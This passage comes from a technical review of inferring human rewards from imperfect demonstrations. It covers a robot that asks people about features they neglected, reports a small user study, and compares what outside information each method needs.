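$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

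Here $\theta_i$ measures how much the person cares about feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ measures how carefully they demonstrated it. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. For example, if someone carries a mug past a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

The robot compares the person's demonstrations with simulated ones to find features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which feature they neglected and asks for new demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it uses a high coefficient for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low one in the old ones.

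In simulation, this generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations with a real robot arm and 12 people, whom they told to care about four things, including the distance to the laptop. Adding demonstrations after an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 on average. The reward fell by 0.018 when people added demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot only showed them what it had learned.

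The differences between explanations and the alternatives were statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether people can use a correct explanation but did not test whether the robot can find the neglected feature.

Consistent mistakes are a particular problem for this method. If someone always passes close to the laptop because the arm moves more easily that way, their demonstrations vary little, so the robot would not be prompted to ask about it.

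### What the remedies need from outside

Each remedy relies on information that the demonstrations don't contain:

| Method | What someone has to supply | Part played by people in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | A list of possible biases | Judged simulated choices |
| Shah and colleagues | Rewards for some tasks, or an assurance that the demonstrator is nearly optimal | None |
| Laidlaw and Dragan | The reward, in the tests so far | Played a game whose goal was known |
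| Viano and colleagues | A limit on the difference in dynamics | None |
| Kim and colleagues | A limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, and a worse policy | None |
| Merker and colleagues | The relevant features, and further demonstrations on request | Demonstrated goals that the researchers assigned |

Some of this information is much easier to get than the rest. An engineer can measure how two cars differ, and a robot can ask another question. A limit on how far someone's behavior falls short of optimal is harder to justify, because judging the shortfall usually requires some idea of what the person wants.

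Only Merker and colleagues inferred rewards from people's own demonstrations, and they could check the inferred rewards because they had assigned the goals. Researchers can't check them this way when people pursue goals of their own. They could ask people what they wanted, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with details as minor as the order of the questions.
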